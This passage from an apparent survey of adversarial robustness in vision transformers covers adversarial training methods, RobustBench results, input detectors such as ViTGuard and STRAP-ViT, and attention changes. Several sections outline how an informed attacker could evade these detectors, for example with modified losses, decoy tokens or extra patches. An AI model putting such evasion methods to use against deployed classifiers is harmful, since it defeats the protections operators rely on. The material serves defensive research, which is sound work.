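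Perturbation Random Masking (PRM) erases the perturbation from a random share k of the image patches before each PGD step, and k also falls from 1 to 0 during the warm-up. A CIFAR-10 image has 64 patches in these models, so halfway through the warm-up PRM erases the perturbation from 32 of them. Neither method adds passes through the model.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ConViT is a ViT with some of the built-in preferences of a CNN.

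| Model | Robust accuracy, neither method | ARD | PRM | Both | Clean accuracy, neither | Clean accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.06% | 49.65% | 50.01% | 50.03% | 83.16% | 84.90% |
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62% | 45.45% | 45.68% | 45.99% | 75.46% | 79.60% |
| Swin-B | 46.89% | 44.38% | 47.25% | 47.50% | 83.36% | 84.16% |
| ConViT-B | 34.21% | 49.16% | 49.28% | 49.33% | 61.54% | 85.80% |

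The largest gain by far was on ConViT-B, which had evidently trained badly without the warm-up, reaching only 61.54% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the two methods together raised ViT-B's robust accuracy from 28.81% to 34.62%, but Swin-B's only from 37.91% to 38.61%. This suggests that the methods mainly help training runs that would otherwise go wrong. Mo and colleagues chose the best warm-up length separately for each model and method and didn't report the variation between runs, so gains of about one point are weak evidence. Testing whether attention and image patches matter at all here would require comparing ARD and PRM with a plain warm-up that slowly raises ε.

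### AGAT: dropping tokens to save time

In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the computation needed for each pass. They began with Fast AT, which attacks each image with a single step from a random starting point. Even so, ViT-Base took 86 hours to train on eight A100 graphics cards, compared with 14 hours for ResNet-50.

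Attention-Guided Adversarial Training (AGAT) drops tokens during training. After each attention step, it adds up the attention each token receives and drops the 10% of tokens with the lowest totals, but always keeps the class token. Patch-Fool uses the same total to choose its target. In a 12-layer model, the last layer processes about 31% (0.9¹¹) of the tokens. The reasoning is that a token with little influence on the others also contributes little to the gradient, so the attack remains almost as strong without it.

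The table compares AGAT with randomly dropping 40% of the image patches at the input. Robust accuracy is measured on ViT-Base under 100 steps of PGD, with a separate model for each budget.

| Training method | GFLOPs | Hours | Clean, 2/255 model | Robust, 2/255 | Clean, 4/255 model | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 17.5 | 86 | 70.31% | 50.06% | 65.18% | 33.39% |
| Random dropping | 10.5 | 55 | 65.80% | 36.81% | 61.16% | 30.01% |
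| AGAT | 10.1 | 56 | 70.41% | 51.11% | 67.93% | 34.78% |

AGAT cut training time by 35% with no loss of accuracy, while dropping tokens at random lowered robust accuracy at 2/255 by 13 points. AGAT's apparent improvement over training with all tokens is less certain, because Wu and colleagues list the all-token model at 50.06% in one table and 49.26% in another, so a difference of one point may not mean much. When AGAT dropped enough tokens to cut computation by about 60%, robust accuracy at 2/255 fell to 48.20%.

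After training with AGAT, the model uses all of its tokens, so AGAT doesn't create the weakness that SlowFormer and DeSparsify exploit in models that prune tokens during inference.

### When overfitting is harmless

Fast AT can fail suddenly when the model learns to resist the single-step attack but not a stronger one, and its robust accuracy collapses. When Wu and colleagues repeated the all-token training three times, it was unstable, and robust accuracy occasionally fell to zero. Dropping tokens made training steadier, even when the tokens were chosen at random. Robust overfitting is a slower problem that also affects training with stronger attacks. The model keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on new attacked images. To avoid this, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* keeps the version of the model that did best under a single-step attack during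 training.

Overfitting can also be benign, meaning that a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved in April that this can happen in adversarial training of a simplified ViT. The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- There are two classes, and each image consists of a few vectors. One is a fixed signal for the class, and the rest are random noise at right angles to the signals.
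- The model has one attention layer and a fixed linear output. Training changes only the query, key and value matrices.
- The vectors have far more entries than the square of the number of training images.
- The attacker can move each vector by a distance of up to τ, and training always finds the worst such change.

Let ‖μ‖ be the length of the signal and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the sample size, the training loss under attack approaches zero. The error on new attacked images is then at most

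exp(−C(‖μ‖ − τ)² / σ²)

where C is a constant. (Zhang and colleagues write the bound with a signal-to-noise ratio, but it is equivalent.) In effect, the attacker can shorten the signal by τ. Suppose the bound without an attack, where τ = 0, is 0.01%. If τ is half the signal's length, the exponent falls to a quarter of its size and the bound rises to 10%.

The size of τ also determines what the model learns. If τ is small, training works much as it does on clean images, and attention learns to pick out the signal. If τ is moderate, the attack cancels the difference between signal and noise in the attention scores. The attention weights then stay almost equal, so the ViT behaves like a linear model. It can still overfit harmlessly, but it needs a stronger signal or more data. If τ is large compared with the signal, the guarantee no longer applies.

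Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on artificial data and three small image datasets agree with the theory. However, the theory is still far from describing a full-size ViT. ImageNet has 1.3 million training images, so the third assumption would require vectors with well over a trillion entries, whereas a token in ViT-Base has 768. Attention also remains useful in at least some adversarially trained ViTs, since the tokens that AGAT dropped came mostly from the background. The proof shows that overfitting need not ruin robustness, but developers can't use it to determine when it is safe to keep training.

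### The standings on RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models. They test each model with AutoAttack and lower its score if someone finds a better attack. An eligible defense must generally have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and run without an optimization loop. These rules exclude many defenses that only make attacks harder to run, so adversarially trained models dominate the list.

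In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published results for 21 robust ImageNet models, chosen mainly from the February 2025 ranking. They tested every model on the same 1,000 images with a budget of 4/255. The table shows a selection. Swin is a ViT variant that computes attention within small windows.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |
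| Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | Transformer | 197 million | 79.0% | 61.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem | CNN | 198 million | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | CNN | 89 million | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| ViT-B with stem | ViT with convolutional stem | 87 million | 76.8% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| XCiT-L12 | Transformer | 104 million | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (2020) | CNN | 69 million | 70.5% | 40.0% |

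Swin-L has the highest score, but it leads the best CNN by less than two points, and among models with nearly 90 million parameters the best CNN is ahead. With 1,000 images, chance alone can move a score of 60% by about three points in either direction, although using the same images for every model makes the comparison somewhat more reliable. These images also seem slightly easier than average, since Singh and colleagues measured only 54.7% for their ViT-B with a stem. On ImageNet, the choice between a transformer and a modern CNN matters less than size and training. Four ConvNeXt models with the same kind of stem rise from 50.1% to 60.5% as they grow from 29 to 198 million parameters.

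On CIFAR-10, where the standard budget is 8/255, CNNs are far ahead of transformers. The best model on RobustBench is a very large Wide ResNet with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images. The best transformer, XCiT-L12, ranks 44th with 91.73% and 57.58%. RobustBench lists it as using extra data but doesn't mention synthetic images. The 16-point gap in robust accuracy therefore reflects differences in data as well as architecture. A much smaller Wide ResNet reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million synthetic images, while a Wide ResNet that relied on ordinary pretraining reached 54.92%, less than XCiT-L12. The ranking includes no transformer trained on synthetic images at this scale and no entries newer than 2024.

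The same page has an example of why AutoAttack isn't always enough. MeanSparse, which adds a step to a trained model to suppress small variations in its internal features, seemed to raise the top Wide ResNet's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the added step with a smoother function when computing gradients lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's. Reznik and colleagues left out the MeanSparse versions of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L because they wanted models independent of the originals.

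*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) argues for using more data and larger models, and these rankings support that argument. The main obstacle is compute, because every training step has to include an attack.

One way to spread that cost is to make a shared component robust. Many vision-language models use a public CLIP image encoder, so a robust version could protect all of them. The encoder produces a vector instead of class scores, which means that training needs a different loss. One option is to compare the new encoder f_θ with a frozen copy of the original, f₀:

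minimize over θ: the average of max ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

The attack searches for the change to an image that moves its vector farthest from the original position, and training then moves the vector back toward that position. This requires no labels. If the new encoder's vectors stay close enough to the old ones, a language model that works with the original encoder can use the new one without retraining. As with classifiers, the training targets only changes within the budget.

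### Ranking models without attacking them

Testing also takes a lot of computing time. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on an H100 graphics card to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images for a single Swin-L model. Their alternative, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), ranked 14 models in 18 seconds.

SGA assumes that a robust model's output depends mostly on the visible structure of an image, such as the outline of an object, whereas the pixels that affect a fragile model's output are more scattered. It uses about ten unlabeled images, which don't have to resemble the model's usual data. For each image, it computes the gradient of the loss for the model's own prediction. It then converts the image and the gradient into edge maps and gives a higher score the more closely the two maps match.

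Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 systems, including image classifiers and vision-language models. For every pair of comparable models, they checked whether SGA put the two in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack. It did so for 83.7% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. At that rate, about 15 of the 91 pairs in a group of 14 models would be in the wrong order. Agreement fell substantially when they shuffled the positions of the gradient values, which supports the idea that the spatial pattern matters.

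Wang and colleagues present SGA as a first stage of evaluation, which could help a developer decide which of many models to test fully. It ranks models but doesn't measure their robust accuracy, and it can only compare models built for the same task and threat model. SGA and PGD both depend on the input gradient, so a defense that distorts gradients might make the results of both misleading.

### Resistance to changes outside the training budget

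Adversarial training against one norm can also give some protection against others. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT only on ℓ∞ attacks, and it also kept part of its accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. They found that the convolutional stem helped more under ℓ2 and ℓ1 than under ℓ∞, though it helped under all three.

Protection against adversarial patches is weaker. In the Patch-Fool experiments, a small DeiT trained on ℓ∞ attacks still failed on most images when the attacker controlled a single image patch. A defender who expects stickers could train on adversarial patches, as Navaneet and colleagues did against SlowFormer. Some transfer attacks with a larger budget of 16/255 also often fool adversarially trained models.

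Natural changes can affect adversarially trained models more than ordinary ones. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the accuracy of three models trained against small ℓ∞ changes ranged from 22.0% to 38.8%. Fog is an unfavorable case for adversarial training, but the method helps on average across the benchmark's full set of corruptions.

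Training on natural corruptions has a similar limit. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Despite the title, these corruptions weren't chosen to fool the model, so the study has no inner maximization and doesn't measure resistance to attacks. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy images, and training on noise didn't help with blur. Neither kind of training changed accuracy on clean images much.

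To find the cause, Gao and colleagues then applied the final classification layer to the class token after every layer, which gives the model's provisional answer at that point. In the fine-tuned models, the correct class appeared in earlier layers, and its probability was higher than in the original model in the middle and later layers. Fine-tuning on blur also changed how widely the model spread its attention, more than fine-tuning on noise did.

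They examined the features themselves with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal values into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. They compared the features of each clean image with those of its blurred copy. The similarity was nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, so they concluded that the improvement may not depend on fundamentally different features. This evidence is indirect, because two models can show the same similarity between clean and blurred images while using different features. The test also covered only the second-to-last layer.

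Reznik and colleagues generated images to make pairs of robust models disagree, and these images are even further from the training conditions. The researchers tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench on the full set. When choosing between the two candidate classes, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

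## Detecting attacked inputs from attention and patch statistics

A detector examines each image as it arrives and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, unlike adversarial training, which modifies the weights to make the classifier more resistant. The detector accepts the image, rejects it or tries to repair it, for example by blanking out a suspicious region. This suits an operator who uses a pretrained ViT and lacks the resources to retrain it. Some detectors resemble the defenses that block backdoor triggers, but they protect models that nobody has tampered with. Detection also differs from purification, which repairs every input with a generative model.

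### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags, and its detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags. Most detectors score each image and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 images a day, and 100 of them are attacked. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 97% catches 97 attacks but also flags 4,995 clean images, so only about one alarm in 52 is real. If a higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate to 1% and the detection rate to 93%, about one alarm in 12 is real. If half of the images were attacked, 95% of the first detector's alarms would be real, so a detector that looks excellent in a balanced test can still raise mostly false alarms in use.

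Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC covers every threshold, including those with far too many false alarms, so a detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at a low false-positive rate. In one test of the ViTGuard detector, the two component scores had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.96, but together they caught only 43.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

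### How ViTGuard works

In *ViTGuard*, Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024) compare each image with a partly reconstructed copy of itself. The copy comes from a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing image patches from the visible ones. It trains only on clean images, so it tends to fill the gaps with ordinary content instead of adversarial changes. Detection has four steps:

1. Hide a random 98 of the 196 image patches and let the autoencoder fill them in. The other 98 stay as they were.
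2. Run the classifier on the original image x and the reconstructed image x′.
3. Measure how far apart the two runs are at one chosen layer.
4. Flag the image if either of two distances exceeds its threshold.

The two distances are

d_attn = ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖₂ and d_cls = ‖c(x) − c(x′)‖₂

Here c is the class token's vector, and a estimates how much each image patch has contributed to the class token through attention. ViTGuard computes a by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, much as the attack SAGA does. Reconstructing a clean image should barely change either quantity. Reconstructing an attacked image removes part of the perturbation, so both should change more.

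An adversarial patch that covers one image patch escapes a single random mask half the time. For patch attacks, Sun and colleagues therefore run the autoencoder twice, so that it reconstructs the whole image. They run it only once for changes spread across the image, but an operator doesn't know which attack to expect and would have to run it twice on every image. Each run takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 for the classifier. With two runs and a second classification, processing an image takes about 26 times as long as classification alone.

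The method also depends partly on attack examples. The best layer varies between datasets, and Sun and colleagues choose the one that best detects attacks made with the fast gradient sign method on a validation set. This was the last layer for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the second for Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes.

### What ViTGuard caught

Sun and colleagues tested nine attacks on two versions of ViT-Base, one with 16-pixel image patches and one with 32-pixel patches. The table gives detection rates on Tiny-ImageNet, counting only attacked images that fooled the classifier. C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error.

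| Attack | 16-pixel model, 1% false positives | 16-pixel model, 5% | 32-pixel model, 1% | 32-pixel model, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| C&W | 86.7% | 96.4% | 89.7% | 96.2% |
| Patch-Fool | 93.4% | 97.3% | 71.8% | 83.7% |
| Transfer from a small DeiT (TR) | 88.2% | 98.9% | 50.7% | 87.4% |
| Transfer from ResNet-18 (SGM) | 43.2% | 86.8% | 12.9% | 46.2% |

ViTGuard's results are weakest on attacks transferred from a CNN. On the two CIFAR datasets, its detection rates were at least 95% at a 5% false positive rate. The drop on Tiny-ImageNet makes it hard to predict how well it would do on the full ImageNet, which these tests didn't include.

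The comparison covered seven earlier detectors, six of them designed for CNNs. One, which uses local contrast statistics, was nearly perfect against the fast gradient sign method but had an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.56 against adversarial patches. Another, which reconstructs the image with a generative network and compares the classifier's output probabilities, had AUCs of at least 0.925 against adversarial patches. It also beat ViTGuard against Patch-Fool on the 32-pixel Tiny-ImageNet model (0.967 to 0.931).

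Much of ViTGuard's advantage comes from what it compares. With the same autoencoder on the 16-pixel model, comparing attention gave an AUC of 0.994 against Patch-Fool, versus 0.828 for comparing output probabilities and 0.668 for using reconstruction error. Attention worked less well on CaiT, a ViT variant that adds the class token only in its last layers. The attention score's AUCs there were 0.69 to 0.79, while the class-token score stayed above 0.90.

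The earlier *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (Lemarchant, Li and colleagues, 2023) found attention less useful. It tested four signals and found that the balance of coarse and fine detail in the image and the uncertainty of the model's output separated clean from attacked images better than internal features or the distance attention reaches across the image. The two results are compatible, because Lemarchant and colleagues compared an image's attention with an average over clean images, while ViTGuard compares it with the attention for a copy of the same image. Attention probably varies so much between ordinary photographs that an average is a poor reference.

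### An attacker who knows about ViTGuard

To get past a detector, an adversarial example has to fool the classifier and also keep its detection score below the threshold. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding ViTGuard's two distances to the C&W loss:

L = L_C&W + β₁ Σₗ d_attn + β₂ Σₗ d_cls

The sums run over all layers. The attacker knows the classifier, the autoencoder and the detection method. Sun and colleagues tried weights β from 0.00001 to 1,000 and kept those that evaded detection most often. The table shows the share of images that fooled the classifier without being flagged.

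| Dataset | No detector | ViTGuard, 1% false positives | ViTGuard, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.8% | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 42.4% | 11.6% | 5.6% |

The ViTGuard paper concludes that the adaptive attack fails, but comparison with the ordinary C&W attack suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. Ordinary C&W fooled the undefended classifiers on nearly every image. At a 1% false positive rate, it evaded ViTGuard on 3% to 7% of CIFAR-100 images, depending on the model, and on 10% to 13% of Tiny-ImageNet images. The adaptive attack was therefore clearly better than ordinary C&W on CIFAR-100 but no real improvement on Tiny-ImageNet, even though its designers knew everything about the defense.

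A stronger attack could change at least two features of the loss. The loss keeps penalizing the distances after they fall below the threshold, which uses effort that could go into fooling the classifier. It also doesn't average over random masks, which is the usual way to attack a randomized defense. Sun and colleagues say random masking hinders the attacker, but they don't report a test with averaging. Their results show that ViTGuard withstands one adaptive attack, but a better one could evade it more often.

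### Detectors that learn from attacked images

A simpler approach is to train a small classifier to separate clean from attacked images. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, trained a single linear layer on the class token's values from the last four layers of a small ViT. After training on PGD images with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the detector was 99.5% accurate on new images from the same attack. On C&W images, its accuracy was 56.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The C&W attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.1%.

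The detector also did no better than chance on PGD images with a budget of 0.001, but that failure matters less because the classifier still got 89.2% of those images right. Rando and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, also trained one linear layer on a ViT's internal features. Using three models and ImageNet images, they report AUCs above 0.95 on each of six attacks, including PGD, C&W and Patch-Fool. They say the detector can withstand adaptive attacks, but these scores don't support that claim because all six are standard attacks aimed only at the classifier. An attacker with the detector's weights could add the detector's output to the loss, and the gradient through a linear layer is easy to compute.

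### Pixel jumps at image-patch borders

According to Ma and colleagues, Patch Vestiges (2022) measures how much the values of neighboring pixels differ across image-patch borders and trains a classifier on those statistics. They tested it on CIFAR-10.

Such steps might appear because of how a ViT embeds an image. The gradient for the pixels of image patch i is Eᵀgᵢ, where E is the embedding matrix and gᵢ is the gradient for that patch's token. Pixels on opposite sides of a patch border get their gradients from different tokens, so their changes need not match. With a budget of 8/255, one pixel can rise by 8 levels while its neighbor falls by 8, which widens the step between them by 16.

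The signal therefore depends on the attack following a ViT's gradients across much of the image. Adversarial examples made on a CNN surrogate may lack the steps at patch borders, because a CNN has no patch grid. An adversarial patch creates strong edges around itself but leaves most borders in the grid unchanged. Someone attacking a ViT directly could penalize differences in the perturbation across borders, or average the gradient over shifted copies of the image to blur the grid. The survey deliberately omits experimental results, so it has no evidence on how Patch Vestiges performs against these attacks.

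### Tokens that receive unusual attention

ARMRO, sometimes called ARMOR, looks for adversarial patches that capture attention. In *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) observed that such patches are active in only a few layers. ARMRO adds up the attention each token receives in those layers, covers the most suspicious image patches with an average color, and classifies the result. Liu and colleagues report that it detects more than 95% of adversarial patches.

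Sun and colleagues compared ARMRO with ViTGuard on the two CIFAR datasets, using the Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool attacks. Between 3.9% and 9.8% of attacks succeeded against ARMRO, compared with fewer than 1% against ViTGuard. The comparison favors ViTGuard because it only has to reject an attacked image, while ARMRO has to recover the correct class.

Both attacks in that test are designed to draw attention, but an attacker doesn't have to do this, since Patch-Fool did nearly as much damage without its attention-based parts. An adversarial patch made that way may still draw some attention, but an attacker could add a penalty to keep the total low. An attacker could also use more patches than ARMRO masks. Sun and colleagues set ARMRO to mask five image patches and attacked four, so an attacker with six would always have at least one left. They didn't test ARMRO against either change.

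### STRAP-ViT: transforming tokens with unusual statistics

The most recent of these methods looks for unusual tokens before any attention takes place. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, use softmax to turn each token's entries into a list of probabilities, p. They compare p with q, the average of such lists at the same position in clean images. The score is

s = √(H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)), where m = (p + q) / 2

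and H is the entropy, which is highest when all probabilities are equal. The quantity under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and it is zero when p and q are the same. Suppose a token had only two entries and q were (0.5, 0.5). A token with p = (0.6, 0.4) would score 0.07, and one with p = (1, 0) would score 0.46.

STRAP-ViT then alters the two, four or eight highest-scoring tokens. It applies a random selection of three transformations in random order: limiting the token's length, shrinking and shifting it, and passing it through softmax. It leaves the other tokens unchanged, so clean accuracy for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet falls only from 80.5% to 80.1%. A 40×40-pixel adversarial patch lowers accuracy to 3.6% without the defense and to 78.8% with it.

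The method assumes that the attack is concentrated in a few tokens. If an attack slightly changes all 196 image patches, the method might find no token that stands out, and transforming eight patches would leave most of the perturbation in place.

Some of the published results can't be accepted as reported. The accuracies for images with two, three and four adversarial patches are identical to those for single patches of three sizes from a different attack, and one reported accuracy is 100.3%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that the altered tokens should cover at least half of the adversarial patch, but in the test with two patches of 40 by 40 pixels, the four altered tokens cover at most 1,024 of the 3,200 adversarial pixels, or 32%.

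Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. They trained the adversarial patch to work under all three transformations and kept its score below the highest score of any token in the clean image. Accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline.

A token from the adversarial patch can satisfy that limit and still be altered. If STRAP-ViT alters the four highest-scoring tokens, for example, it will alter one that ranks second. To avoid this, all of the adversarial patch's tokens would have to score below at least four clean ones. An attacker could also place a few high-scoring decoys elsewhere in the image, so that STRAP-ViT alters those instead. The published test covers neither strategy, so the 15% drop is a lower bound on the damage an informed attacker could do.

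## Changing the attention mechanism to resist attack

Several detectors look for tokens that attract unusual attention. A designer can instead change the attention mechanism so that such tokens gain less influence. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2022) supports this idea with the finding that ViTs are more robust than CNNs to naturally corrupted image patches but less robust to adversarial ones.

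They compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50 and DeiT-T with ResNet-18, and trained both CNNs with DeiT's recipe. For natural corruption, they applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to random image patches at the highest severity. The attack could change the pixels in one to four image patches to any value, and ran for up to 10,000 steps. The table shows the share of images each model got wrong, among those both models in the pair had classified correctly before the patches were changed.

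| Model | 32 corrupted | 96 corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 attacked | 2 attacked | 4 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-S | 1.8% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8% | 31.6% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-T | 6.4% | 14.6% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their attention maps, DeiT gives little weight to naturally corrupted patches, even when these cover the main object, but more to adversarial ones. They also found that the pixel to which the output was most sensitive lay inside the adversarial patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-S, compared with 0.17% on ResNet-50. But the patch accounted for only about 2% of DeiT-S's total gradient.

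Other architectures give more direct evidence. MLP-Mixer splits the image into patches as a ViT does but has no attention, and one adversarial patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50. Swin, which computes attention only within small windows, was also about as robust as the CNNs.

The ViT remained the weaker model when the attacker could change one image patch by only 8/255. The attack fooled DeiT-T on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. Fu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking at that budget with DeiT-S and ResNet-50. Differences in how the CNNs were trained may explain the disagreement, since training a CNN with DeiT's recipe made it much more resistant to patch attacks in Bai and colleagues' tests.

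### Smoothing the attention weights

The remedy that Gu and colleagues propose is to divide every attention logit by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax:

α(i, j) = exp(Z(i, j) / T) / Σₖ exp(Z(i, k) / T)

Here Z(i, j) is the scaled dot product of query i with key j. A higher temperature narrows the gaps between logits, so the token with the highest logit gets a smaller share of the attention. Suppose an adversarial patch gives its token a logit of 6, and three other tokens have logits of 3, 2 and 1.

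| Temperature | Attacked token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 | 85.7% | 8.5% | 4.0% | 1.8% |

Gu and colleagues smoothed attention with temperatures from 1 to 1.3, where higher values smooth more. They report lower fooling rates for DeiT-T and DeiT-S with little loss of clean accuracy, but they show both results only in a plot. Smoothing also helped LeViT but made almost no difference to Swin. It adds no weights, so an operator could apply it to a trained model.

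An attacker can compensate for the temperature. In the example, raising the attacked token's logit from 6 to about 7 restores its 93% share at a temperature of 1.3. Smoothing also makes it easier to search for an attack that raises the logit, because softmax is less flat there. The attacked token's weight changes by 0.094 per unit of logit at a temperature of 1.3, compared with 0.065 at 1. Jain and Dutta rescaled the logits for this reason, to make an attack stronger.

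Gu and colleagues don't say whether they computed their adversarial patches on the smoothed model or the original. They also didn't run AutoAttack or combine smoothing with adversarial training. A good test would be to run Attention-Fool, which raises the logits directly, on the smoothed model.

### Other changes to attention

Later methods alter different parts of the network. Some of them change only how the model learns.

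| Method | What changes | Where | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP with ADL | Tokens mix with their neighbors, and a loss spreads attention | Before attention in every block, and in the training loss | Yes |
| RSPC | Training hides sensitive image patches and aligns features | Training only | Yes |
| SATA | Tokens form groups by their likeness to nearby tokens | Between attention and the small network after it | No |
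| ReiT | Attention outputs gain a random term | Every attention head | Yes, usually adversarial training |
| NeuroShield-ViT | Selected internal values shrink | Chosen layers | No, but it needs attacked images |
| FDT | Queries, keys and values combine several scales, and some tokens skip the block | Every block | Yes |

SATA (2025) relies on spatial autocorrelation, which measures how much a value at one place resembles the values around it. An attacker can alter the token features used to compute this measure by changing pixels, so an adaptive attack would have to include the grouping step. Because SATA works on an already trained model, researchers could add it to an adversarially trained ViT and test whether it adds robustness.

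### Robustness to corruption: TAP and RSPC

A corruption benchmark measures average performance under changes fixed in advance, such as fog or blur, while an attack searches for the most harmful change to one image on one model. The two can give very different results. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, corrupting 32 image patches fooled DeiT-S on 1.8% of images, while attacking a single patch fooled it on 61.5%.

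Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, studied robustness to image corruption. They observed that nearly all tokens in a ViT's deeper layers attend to the same few tokens, and that adding noise to the image can change which tokens those are. They call this token overfocusing and address it in two ways.

Token-aware average pooling (TAP) mixes information from neighboring tokens into each token before attention. It computes several averages of nearby tokens at increasing spacing, and a small network sets their weights for each token. One option leaves the token unchanged, so the network can turn pooling off where it doesn't help.

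The second change, the attention diversification loss (ADL), penalizes tokens for attending to the same places. If Aᵢ is the list of attention weights for token i and Ā is the average of these lists, the loss for one layer is

L_ADL = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(Aᵢ, Ā)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists with the same proportions. Before this calculation, ADL sets to zero any weight below twice the equal share. If all 196 tokens attend to the same place, the loss is 1. If each attends to a different place, it falls to 1/√196, or about 0.07. One way to achieve this is for each token to attend to itself, and Guo and colleagues did see such a diagonal pattern in models trained with ADL alone. Adding TAP widened the pattern to nearby tokens.

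Training a robust ViT variant called FAN with both methods lowered its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption, from 46.1% to 43.7%. The methods also raised clean accuracy from 83.9% to 84.3% and added almost no computation. Much of the improvement was on noise. The error fell from 40.1% to 33.9% for Gaussian noise but rose slightly, from 61.6% to 62.1%, for elastic distortion.

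The other benchmarks contain unusual photographs, artistic renditions and sequences of slightly changed images. None involves an attacker, so these results are not evidence that TAP and ADL resist attacks. TAP could weaken or strengthen the effect of an adversarial patch, because averaging dilutes the attacked token but also spreads some of its content to neighboring tokens before attention begins.

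RSPC, from *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (2023) by the same three researchers, is closer to adversarial training. It has the same min-max form, but its adversary chooses only which image patches to hide and never adjusts individual pixels. A small network picks 10% of the patches and replaces them with random noise. The network learns to make the ViT's internal features change as much as possible, and the ViT learns to keep them stable:

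minimize over the ViT, maximize over the selector: L(x) + λ · (1/M) Σₗ ‖Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(x̂)‖²

Here L(x) is the classification loss on the clean image, x̂ is the image with hidden patches, Fₗ gives the features after layer l, and M is the number of layers. Choosing patches takes one pass through the small network, which Guo and colleagues report is about 80 times faster than even a one-step attack. After training, the ViT runs as usual without the selector.

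RSPC lowered FAN's mean corruption error from 46.1% to 44.5%. Hiding randomly chosen patches instead lowered it only to 45.6%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the sensitive patches.

Guo and colleagues also report better results against PGD and Patch-Fool. In the Patch-Fool test, RSPC did better than the original model and versions adversarially trained with a small budget of 1/255. However, every model in that comparison, even the undefended one, kept at least 66% accuracy, whereas Fu and colleagues' attack had left DeiT-S with less than 10%. The test probably used a mild form of the attack, unless FAN is unusually resistant. The comparison also doesn't include a model that combines RSPC with adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether an adversarially trained ViT would benefit from RSPC.

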